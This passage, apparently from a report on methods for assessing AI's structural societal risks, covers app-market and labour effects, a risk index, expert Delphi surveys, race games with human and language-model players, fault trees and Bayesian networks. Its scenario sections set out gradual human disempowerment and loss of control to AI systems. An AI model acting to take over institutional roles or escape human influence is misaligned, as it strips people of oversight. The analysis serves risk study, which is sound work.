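The final outcome also depends on whether people use the software after its release. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new apps in several online stores. In Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

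If the number of new apps doubles and total use stays flat, the average new app gets half as many users. Developers who did not use AI also lose users, a spillover that no study of individual productivity would detect. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or are good but hard to find in a crowded store. This matters for policy because better search would help if good apps are hard to find, but would do little if the extra apps are poor.

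Cheaper production has had different effects elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues cite work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers still gained from the wider choice, because many obscure books that each please a few people can add up to a sizeable benefit. Goldberg and Lam found that AI greatly expanded supply on a marketplace for stock images and crowded out established sellers. An assessor would have missed these effects on readers and sellers by measuring only the average quality of the books or the number of images.

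Job applications may suffer from the same abundance. A careful cover letter used to show that an applicant had made an effort, but it no longer does when anyone can produce one in seconds. If an employer has time to read 50 applications and AI raises the number it receives from 50 to 200, three-quarters go unread, including some from people who wrote their own letters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI can also lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. If so, a rise in job advertisements would be a poor sign of a healthy labour market, and studies that rely on advertisements would need to allow for this.

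### Trust, news and public administration

There is much less evidence about political effects. Payroll companies record millions of jobs every month, but nobody keeps a comparable record of public trust or the quality of official decisions. Elections are rare, and almost everyone in a country experiences the same campaign, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare them with.

Kilian says it is widely believed that social media contributed to the results of the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election, with algorithms reinforcing the effect. That belief is only weak evidence that the effect exists, and it doesn't show how large the effect was. A platform could run a better test by changing its algorithm for everyone in some randomly chosen towns and leaving it alone in others. Changing it for scattered individuals would miss what they pass on to friends. Neither test would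 capture how politicians adapt their messages to the algorithm, because those changes affect people in both groups.

AI's effect on trust is similarly hard to measure. Suppose a survey finds that 40 per cent of chatbot users trust the news, compared with 50 per cent of other people. AI may have reduced their trust, or people who already distrusted journalists may have turned to chatbots. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by interviewing the same people before and after they start using AI. They would still miss any effect shared by users and non-users alike, such as a general suspicion of video evidence.

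AI summaries could also reduce news coverage for people who never use them. If readers get their answers from the summaries, a local newspaper may lose advertising income and dismiss the reporter who covers the town council, and then all residents lose that coverage. An assessor could measure this loss by counting the council meetings that reporters attend, and comparing towns whose newspapers depended heavily on search engine traffic with towns whose newspapers did not. Surveys of where people get their news would not measure it.

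The gap between AI's effect on individual tasks and its effect on outcomes can be larger in public administration than in software. Suppose a benefits office receives and decides 1,000 appeals a month. AI enables its staff to decide 1,200, but it also helps claimants to write appeals, and they submit 1,500. The backlog grows by 300 a month, although the staff decide 20 per cent more appeals. Whether this is harmful depends on who the new claimants are. If many of them had good cases but previously could not manage the paperwork, a longer queue may accompany fairer results. The office would need to track how many wrong decisions it corrects and how long people wait, as well as how many cases each official closes.

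Kilian is concerned that analysts at intelligence agencies may come to follow whatever patterns an AI system picks out and neglect other dangers. This is conjecture, but an agency could test it by checking whether its teams' reports cover a narrower range of subjects after the teams adopt AI.

### The structural risk index

An assessor who wants to follow many such changes at once may combine them into an index. Kilian proposes one for structural risk, modelled on the indices that companies and governments use to judge political stability. It has four dimensions, each with two variables:

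- Diffusion: how fast AI is advancing, and how widely it has spread among people, industries and states.
- Integration: how far businesses and armed forces have built AI into their work.
- Policy: progress in carrying out good AI policy, and failures such as refusing to adopt safe practices.
- Dependence: how much individuals and organisations rely on AI.

The data would come from sources such as the OECD, the United Nations and Stanford University's AI Index. Where no statistics exist, experts would turn press reports and laws into scores. Kilian says the index would measure forces that shape risk, not any particular risk directly.

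These variables come in different units, so Kilian suggests converting each to a common scale, such as 1 to 10. A common way to do this is to give the lowest country 1 and the highest 10, and to place the others in proportion:

score = 1 + 9 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

On a scale where the lowest country scores 1 and the highest scores 10, a country where 25 per cent of firms use AI scores 5.5 if the lowest share is 5 per cent and the highest is 45 per cent. If the highest share then rises to 85 per cent, the same country's score drops to 3.25, even though its own share has not changed. Comparing scores over time therefore requires fixing the two ends of the scale in advance.

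The index then needs weights, which set how much each dimension counts towards the total. Kilian describes a total score but does not specify the weights. In this invented example, a higher number means more risk, so the policy score is high where policy is weak.

| | Diffusion | Integration | Weak policy | Dependence | Total with equal weights | Total if policy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
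| Country A | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Country B | 5 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

Country A looks riskier than country B with equal weights, but the order reverses if policy counts double. Measurement can't settle which is right, because the answer depends on how far good policy makes up for heavy use of AI. Equal weights are also a choice, and they would let the spread of AI determine three-quarters of the total, because three of Kilian's four dimensions measure how much AI a society has. Kilian concedes that dependence among organisations closely resembles integration. A country where doctors use AI widely and safely could score worse than one with little AI and no rules.

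The number of press reports about military AI may also rise only because journalists have become more interested in it. An index like this could still be useful for choosing which countries or sectors to examine first. Its publisher should show the separate scores and recalculate the ranking with many different weights. If country A comes out ahead under almost all of them, its lead doesn't depend on one particular choice of weights.

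### Usage data and the need for a denominator

Several kinds of data on AI use are already available. They answer a narrower question than the proposed index, but more precisely. AI developers know what people ask their models. The Anthropic Economic Index covers far more activity than a survey could, and it distinguishes between kinds of use. But it covers only one company's customers, and a Claude model classifies the uses. The March 2025 edition included only people using Claude's own apps, while later editions added businesses that connect to the model through their own software, so a shift between editions may reflect a change in who is counted.

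Public traces of AI use are incomplete too. Demirer and colleagues found that code signed by Claude Code, one of Anthropic's programming agents, made up more than 5 per cent of public commits on GitHub by early 2026. This is almost certainly an undercount, because programmers often submit the agent's work under their own names. When the researchers checked their method against GitHub's internal records for agents that work on their own, they found that public traces identified only 24 per cent of users.

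Statistical offices such as the US Census Bureau and Eurostat instead ask samples of firms whether they use AI. These surveys include firms that do not use AI, which are missing from a developer's data. But the measured rate of AI use depends heavily on whether the office counts firms or workers. Suppose an economy has one firm with 1,000 workers and 100 firms with ten workers each, and only the large firm uses AI. Then about 1 per cent of firms use AI, but the large firm employs half of all workers. A yes-or-no question also does not distinguish a firm that tried a chatbot once from one that has automated its accounts.

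None of these sources measures AI's effects on people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* comes closer by regularly updating ADP employment figures by age and exposure to AI. Readers can see whether the employment gap between more and less exposed young workers is growing, and compare it with the trend for older workers in the same occupations. A single index number would hide that comparison.

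An indicator needs a denominator, the total against which to judge a number. Suppose researchers record 50,000 software vulnerabilities in one year and 100,000 in the next, because AI has made these security flaws easier to find. If attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of the flaws in both years, the typical new flaw is no more likely to lead to an attack, even though the count alone suggests that software has become twice as dangerous.

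The share can mislead in the other direction. In this example, the total number of flaws doubles while the share stays steady, so attackers exploit 1,400 flaws in the second year, up from 700 in the first, and companies have twice as many exploited flaws to repair. But many of the flaws may have been in the software for years before AI helped someone find them, and a flaw that its maker has repaired is safer than one that nobody has noticed. To judge whether AI has made software more dangerous, an assessor would need to know how much code people searched, how quickly they fixed what they found, and what proportion of at-risk organisations suffered a break-in.

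## Using expert judgement, scenarios and games

Payroll records and app stores show what AI has already done, so they contain no data on outcomes that have not happened, such as a war that AI helps to start or a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes. To study these outcomes, an assessor can survey experts, who provide rankings and the reasons behind them. An assessor can also write a scenario of how events might unfold, which gives a chain of causes and some signs to watch for. A third method is a game in which people play the decision-makers. It produces a record of their choices, often including some that the game's designers had not thought of.

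### A Delphi study of 24 risks

When experts meet in person, the most senior may speak first and the others may simply agree. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, keeps the experts apart and anonymous. Each answers the same questions and gives reasons. The organisers then show the spread of answers and the reasons to all the experts, who can revise their answers. Some disagreements disappear after a round or two because the experts had only understood a term differently, and those that remain are more likely to be real. Some social pressure persists, since an expert who sees that most others gave a lower number may lower their own without having learned anything.

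Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they put three rounds of questions to 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who put 20 points on each level, for example, gave the risk an average severity of 3 and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards, and once assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

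Competitive dynamics, in which a race leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity without new safeguards, at 3.49. The panel gave them a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, which fell to 7 per cent with mitigation. The centralisation of power scored 3.47, and its chance of causing catastrophic harm fell from 18 to 11 per cent with mitigation. For inequality and unemployment, the chance was still 11 per cent with mitigation.

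Saeri and colleagues suggest that a large fall may mean that experts think a risk is easier to reduce, that efforts are already under way, or that the number had further to fall. The last explanation can't account for the difference here, because competitive dynamics started lower than power centralisation and fell further. The figure of 7 per cent is still doubtful, because it assumes that companies and governments make the effort. They may not do so in a race, since a developer that is careful alone may lose to one that is not. The description of mitigation was also deliberately brief, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another an international treaty.

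### What the percentages mean

Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 20 per cent chance happen about one time in five. The panellists were specialists in AI risk with no tested record of forecasting. Research on long-range forecasts has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

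The study's recruitment method may also have raised the numbers. The researchers compiled a list from conferences and publications, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and opened a public form for volunteers. Of the 826 people they invited from the list or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed either two years' work or three substantial publications on AI governance or risk. People who think the dangers are overblown are less likely to have built such a career or to volunteer for such a survey.

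Participants also rated only the risks they listed as areas of expertise. Sixty-eight listed competitive dynamics, 80 listed power centralisation, and 66 listed inequality and unemployment. A labour economist who had never worked on AI governance or risk would not have qualified to rate inequality and unemployment.

"Catastrophic" covered very different outcomes: more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule, another example on the scale, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts could therefore both answer 16 per cent when one was thinking of a market crash and the other of a war. The financial threshold had been $10 billion until people testing the survey pointed out that some AI risks already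 cost more than that each year.

An average can also hide disagreement, and the panel disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. For example, if nine experts put the chance at 5 per cent and one puts it at 95, the mean is 14 per cent, which none of them believes. Readers also cannot add up the risks to get an overall chance of catastrophe. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent would make at least one catastrophe 85 per cent likely, but the same event could count under several headings, and nobody asked the experts about the combined chance.

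The written reasons may be more useful to a structural assessment than the numbers. One participant called power centralisation stubborn because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which strengthens them further. An assessor can add this reinforcing loop to a causal map and look for evidence of it in company accounts.

### Building a scenario

Scenario analysis aims to prepare people for futures that are plausible, whether or not they are likely. Herman Kahn pioneered the method at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s, and businesses adopted it after Shell used it to cope with the 1973 oil crisis (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024).

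The writer starts with a question, such as how much say citizens will have over their government in 2045, and lists the drivers, the forces that could change the answer. Nearly certain drivers, like an ageing population, belong in every version. Uncertain ones create branch points, where events could go either way. Suppose the writer picks two: whether wages still supply most tax revenue, and whether people still staff the army, the police and the civil service.

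| | People staff the state | AI systems staff the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Wages supply most tax revenue** | The government needs its citizens' work and their obedience, much as today | A general strike would still hurt the government, but no soldier could refuse an order |
| **AI profits supply most tax revenue** | The government could ride out a strike, but officials could still refuse orders | The government needs neither |

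The writer then works out how a country could reach each cell. If income tax receipts fell, for instance, the finance ministry might tax AI companies instead. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would show which way the country was heading.

Scenarios depend heavily on which drivers the writer chooses. Ten yes-or-no drivers would give 1,024 combinations, so almost all of them are left out. Detail can also mislead, because it makes a scenario more convincing while making it less likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only a 33 per cent chance of coming true.

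### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the whole world could end up in the bottom right-hand cell without any AI system seizing power. In this scenario, companies, governments and individuals let AI do more and more of their work and make more of their decisions because it does so better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind. People eventually lose so much influence over the economy, culture and the state that they can't get it back.

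The economic part starts from the fact that people are both workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Businesses supply what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI replaces that work, the money goes elsewhere. The change can reinforce itself, because workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon take over, which makes people easier to replace. In the milder version, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe version, people struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

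Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with their community, which limits the harm it can do. That limit weakens if AI systems can write, spread and select ideas without human help. They could also try out persuasive messages faster than societies learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies easily took on the same character.

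Finally, states have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries whose governments live on oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. AI profits could have the same effect everywhere. Automated police and armies would also remove an old safeguard, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to understand the law and work out how to change it.

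Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state protects people from a harmful economy, it can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer relies on them. The companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax.

All of this rests on the premise that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them, and on the technical premise that AI can take over almost every role people fill. Oil states partly support the first premise, but Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Norway isn't a full test, since Norwegians still work and pay taxes, but it does suggest that the order of events matters and that strong institutions might outlast the need that helped create them.

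### The accumulative pathway

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow route to disaster that ends in a sudden collapse. On this accumulative pathway, many smaller harms from different AI systems weaken societies until a shock that they would once have survived brings them down. Most writing on existential risk from AI focuses instead on a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system destroying humanity in pursuit of some goal.

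The scenario is set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each person has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power and communication systems. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

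Suppose a country's capacity to absorb shocks starts at 100. AI-related harms remove 6 units a year and repairs restore 4, so after 25 years the capacity is 50. A shock of 55 would then cause the country to collapse, although at the start it would have left 45 units to spare. If repairs had matched the harms, the country could have survived that shock in any year. Kasirzadeh's scenario thus depends on harms exceeding repairs for a long time and on the final collapse being permanent.

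Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that none was as closely connected as today's. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but the world economy recovered, so it is weak evidence that such disruption would be permanent. Connections also let undamaged places send help.

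An assessor would have to watch for different signs in the two scenarios. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the world gets visibly worse before it collapses. In the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime could fall, public services could improve and the economy could boom while people lost control of all three. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking influence directly, for example through labour's share of GDP or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

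### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, with society sliding towards disaster without resisting. In the past, people have fought back when a technology threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to produce two opposing camps, people whose jobs and fortunes depend on it and people it has pushed aside.

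People also respond to what they think a technology means, which may differ from what it does. Like the crop forecast, a prediction of disaster from AI could change what it predicts, if enough people came to see advanced AI as a threat and organised to stop it before it existed. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI development. Reactions would also differ between countries. The European Union's tradition of job protection, the Communist Party's control in China and lighter regulation in the United States should lead to separate paths, and Jedlička argues that a good scenario would branch accordingly.

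The word "only" is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and for balancing feedback that limits the damage up to a threshold. In that account, citizens resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and democratic reform. But neither work develops a scenario in which resistance succeeds, so that part of the criticism is right.

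The best reply is that resistance needs leverage, and AI takes that leverage away. Strikes work because employers need workers, and mutinies work because armies need soldiers. In the earlier example, suppose public pressure adds one unit of yearly repair for every 20 units of capacity the country has lost. Capacity then levels off at 60, and the country survives the shock of 55. If AI weakens public pressure so that it adds one unit of repair for every 30 units lost, capacity levels off at 40 and the country does not survive the shock. A balancing loop on the map is therefore no reassurance until someone has judged how strong it is and whether AI will weaken it.

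Much therefore depends on whether people resist while they still have leverage. Hollywood's writers, one of Jedlička's examples, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI when the studios could not do without writers. The machine-breakers are a less encouraging example. Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived, even though their employers still needed workers. International competition makes success even harder. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold AI back to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

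Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for years before a revolt, and that a failed revolt could entrench those in power. The paper offers no systematic procedure for writing better scenarios. An assessor could start by asking at each step who loses, what they could do about it and whose help they would need, and then write at least one branch in which they succeed.

### Playing out an AI race

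In a game, people other than the writer decide what happens at the branch points. The best-documented game about AI is *Intelligence Rising*, which began as free-form role-play and gained formal rules in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. The findings are now dated, because the first session took place two years before ChatGPT appeared and the analysis leaves out sessions that used a newer version with a menu of AI policies.

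Players split into two government teams and two technology company teams. On each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two policy actions, such as poaching a rival's staff or nationalising a company. Teams commit without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, considering each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. The race ends with AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll typically helps determine whether that AI is safe, even after a careful agreement.

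Several patterns recurred across the games. Companies raced each other, and often neglected safety while stressing it to governments. Teams hacked one another to steal research. Companies usually sided with their own governments, which made policy slowly and in reaction to events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. A side about to lose sometimes used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Agreements that teams drafted hastily near the end often broke down within minutes. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The games left the facilitators more worried that an AI race could lead to war.

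### What a game can and cannot show

A single session of a game can expose a flaw in a plan. In one move that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, a company signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. Seeing this move once is enough to show that such a treaty needs inspections. A mathematical model of a race might never reveal this, because its players can make only the moves that the modeller has written down.

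If war broke out in 20 of 43 sessions of a game, that would not mean that a real race had a 47 per cent chance of ending in war, because the rules and the facilitator's decisions affect how often each outcome occurs. For example, if a facilitator rules that a new AI system is safe only on a die roll of five or six, about two-thirds of such systems will fail. Some of the recurring patterns also come from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies pull ahead unless governments act early, so the finding that governments lag behind partly repeats what the designers already believed.

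Who played and how the sessions were recorded also distort the findings. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. This made the moves better informed but left out most kinds of people who would influence a real race. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. Sessions lasted between four and five hours on average, and players faced no real political or personal consequences for starting a war. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had also designed the game and judged the moves. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 sessions.

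Organisers can learn more by changing one rule and comparing the results. They might run ten sessions in which governments can inspect each other's data centres and ten in which they can't. A clear difference would be evidence about how inspections affect players like these, but it wouldn't establish how they would affect presidents.

Games are much cheaper to repeat when language models replace the human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling more than 300 turns. Each side chose its action without seeing the other's. The crises ranged from a test of an alliance to the fear of a first strike, to test whether the models adapted their behaviour to the situation. Running thousands more games would show very precisely how those models act when asked to play a president, but real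 leaders might still act differently.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) shows how easily an observer could misread players' moves in a game. Language models played a repeated race in which two to five companies could develop AI slowly and safely, or go faster at the risk of losing their final reward. Before interpreting any move, the researchers tested whether the models could recall the rules, keep track of the state of play and calculate payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well could still be poor at tracking the game and calculating payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later moves, even though the rules stayed the same. A model that looks reckless may therefore just have miscalculated its payoffs. The same check would be worth running on human players, who can also race because they have misjudged what they could lose.

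## Estimating likelihoods and checking past predictions

Scenarios and games can show how a harm might come about, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing it also needs to know how likely it is. An assessor can estimate this by assigning a probability to each link in a causal pathway and combining the probabilities. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study used this method on a large scale for nuclear accidents. Markets and institutions are harder to break into parts than a reactor, so it also helps to check how earlier predictions about AI and society turned out.

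### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. Every cause below an AND gate must occur, while one is enough below an OR gate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. In this tree, AI produces convincing fakes, human overseers fail to spot them, AI delivers them to persuadable voters, and a platform's algorithm amplifies them.

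Suppose the campaign needs the fakes (probability 0.8), the failure of oversight (0.5), and either targeted delivery (0.3) or amplification (0.4). If these are independent, the chance of at least one of the last two is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.58, and the chance of the harm is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.58, or 23 per cent. Reliable oversight would lower this to zero, whereas stopping the amplification would lower it only to 12 per cent, because targeted delivery would remain.

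An event tree runs forwards from a starting event. In another example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that writes convincing phishing messages. If criminals then have a 50 per cent chance of adapting it, their attack has a 20 per cent chance of getting past existing defences, and an attack that gets past them has a 10 per cent chance of reaching critical infrastructure, the chance of all three happening is 1 per cent.

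A tree covers only the branches its makers include. The election tree has no branch for whether voters believe the fakes or change their minds because of them, which mattered a good deal in 2024. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, think that fault and event trees may be too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which involve economic and political factors as well as failing components.

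Some modellers do not estimate probabilities. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree with six conditions that must all hold for a superintelligent AI to cause a global catastrophe. They left out probabilities because many of the quantities were too uncertain. The tree can still guide action, since preventing any one condition would prevent that catastrophe.

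### Small doubts that multiply

Suppose a pathway has five links, and an assessor thinks each has a probability of between 0.3 and 0.7 if the previous links hold. The probability of the whole pathway is between 0.3⁵ and 0.7⁵, or about 0.2 to 17 per cent. The higher figure is about 70 times the lower. If research established that one link had a probability of exactly 0.5, the range would narrow to about 0.4 to 12 per cent.

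The extremes are unlikely if the errors are unrelated, because some will cancel out. If each probability is also equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, the total will be between roughly 1 and 7 per cent about nine times in ten. But errors are often related, since an assessor who overestimates how readily companies adopt AI will probably overestimate several links at once. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that five quantities have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten quantities have 45. Most current models assume there are no such correlations.

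Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, respond to this uncertainty by using broad bands instead of exact figures. Their framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of affecting the world and the parts of society it could harm. They trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, then multiply conditional probabilities along each one:

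P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The result goes into one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands, which together give a risk level from 0 to 9. The top likelihood band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10. In the five-link example, a probability of 17 per cent would fall into that band but one of 0.2 per cent would not, so even these broad bands don't remove the uncertainty.

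The framework does more than most to include indirect effects. It has terms for how harm grows as it spreads, which Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate with an AI system that makes biased diagnoses. Small harms accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar models and repeat the bias, and medical practice adapts until doctors rely on the models. Estimating the probability of each step still takes judgement about how society works, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimates more subjective.

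When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the framework keeps the highest well-justified estimate. This is a sensible precaution when looking for dangers that deserve more study, but it would mislead a government comparing the costs and benefits of a policy, because the estimates would tend to be too high, probably most of all where assessors disagree most.

### Bayesian networks and loops

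A Bayesian network replaces the gates of a fault tree with conditional probabilities. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its states, depending on the states of the variables that point to it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an AI company faces strong competition. The chance that it cuts safety testing is 50 per cent if competition is strong and 10 per cent if it is weak. The chance of a serious incident is 20 per cent if the company has cut testing and 5 per cent if it hasn't. Overall, the chance that the company cuts testing is 34 per cent (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1), and the chance of an incident is about 10 per cent (0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66 × 0.05).

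The network also works backwards from evidence to causes. If an incident occurs, the probability that the company had cut testing rises from 34 to 67 per cent. The probability that it faced strong competition rises only from 60 to 74 per cent, because competition is one step further from the incident in the network. Someone investigating a single crash would therefore learn more about the company's testing than about the competition it faced.

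*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks for judging when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably likely. Modellers can use a network to combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and can update it when new evidence arrives. A network cannot determine how much risk is intolerable, which the paper calls a societal question.

The main technical obstacle for a structural assessment is that a standard Bayesian network allows no loops. To calculate the probability of a whole situation, the computer starts with variables that have no causes in the network and works forwards through the tables. In a loop, every variable depends on another, so the calculation has no starting point. *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) shows that the tables in a network with a loop may fit exactly one set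 of probabilities, infinitely many or none.

Suppose developers A and B always match each other, so each is fast when the other is fast and careful when the other is careful. These conditional probabilities fit a world in which both are always fast, one in which both are always careful, and any mixture of the two. They describe a coordination game but don't determine how likely a race is. If A copied B while B always did the opposite of A, no joint probabilities would fit.

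The usual remedy is to unroll the loop into time steps, which gives a dynamic Bayesian network. Each variable appears once per year, and the arrows run only from one year to the next, so A's haste this year affects B's haste next year. *Inferring Skin-Brain-Skin Connections from Infodemiology Data using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2024), a medical study, warns that such a network quickly becomes hard to interpret as variables and arrows are added.

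The number of probabilities to estimate also multiplies. Five yes-or-no variables, each influenced by two of the others, need 20 probabilities (5 × 2²). After unrolling, each variable also depends on its own value in the previous year, so each step needs 40 (5 × 2³). Ten yearly steps need 400, plus those for the starting values.

Modellers often avoid this by assuming that the same probabilities apply at every step, as *Gene regulatory network inference* (2018) explains in a survey of methods for mapping how genes control one another. That would reduce the 400 to 40. But a structural assessment is meant to find ways AI changes how people and institutions respond, and fixed probabilities leave out those changes. The choice of time step also matters. Baier and colleagues warn that an artificial notion of time can produce spurious results, which might happen here if a model let developers respond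 once a year when they actually respond every month.

### What the newest methods leave out

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It compares the Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds* with the scenario-based method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025).

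The scenario-based method estimates how often a harmful attempt occurs, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does, first without AI and then with it. Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the expected loss is $20 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected loss is $45 million, and AI accounts for $25 million of it. This method gives detailed estimates for particular attacks and shows which steps to block. A Bayesian network is better at representing how attackers' abilities and defences combine to push a risk past a limit.

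Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which method suits which risk. They note that most current models describe a single point in time, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Many workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building from so little data, since extra detail can make a guess look accurate.

The paper covers catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some ways in which people might lose control of AI. It excludes labour displacement and algorithmic bias, though it notes that some of its questions may apply to them too. This limit is reasonable for one paper, but it leaves out much of what a structural assessment examines. For example, when thousands of firms each hire slightly fewer beginners, there are no attempted attacks to count or to classify as successes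 or failures. Each firm's decision also changes wages and prices for the others, which creates feedback loops.

If regulators adopt these methods as they stand, they will have figures for the risk of a cyberattack but none for a gradual loss of entry-level jobs, and they might then treat the job losses as the smaller risk. Leaving out employment and bias also makes the methods harder to test. Jackson and colleagues say that nobody can test models of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Modellers could check their methods against outcomes in employment and bias, because payroll and hiring records already exist.

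### Pricing imagined disasters

Insurers have some practice estimating losses from events that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise under the US government's terrorism insurance programme in which insurers were asked what they would have to pay if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at an exact street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing in a specified direction.

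Carpenter and colleagues propose regularly estimating the risk of AI catastrophes. An agency writes a detailed catastrophe scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The underwriters also update their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the results into an overall estimate, publishes it with the scenario and repeats the process. If underwriters judged that a certain kind of disaster would happen once in 50 years on average and cost $100 billion, it would add $2 billion a year to the expected loss. If no such disaster had happened yet, an analyst who counted only past disasters would put that figure at zero.

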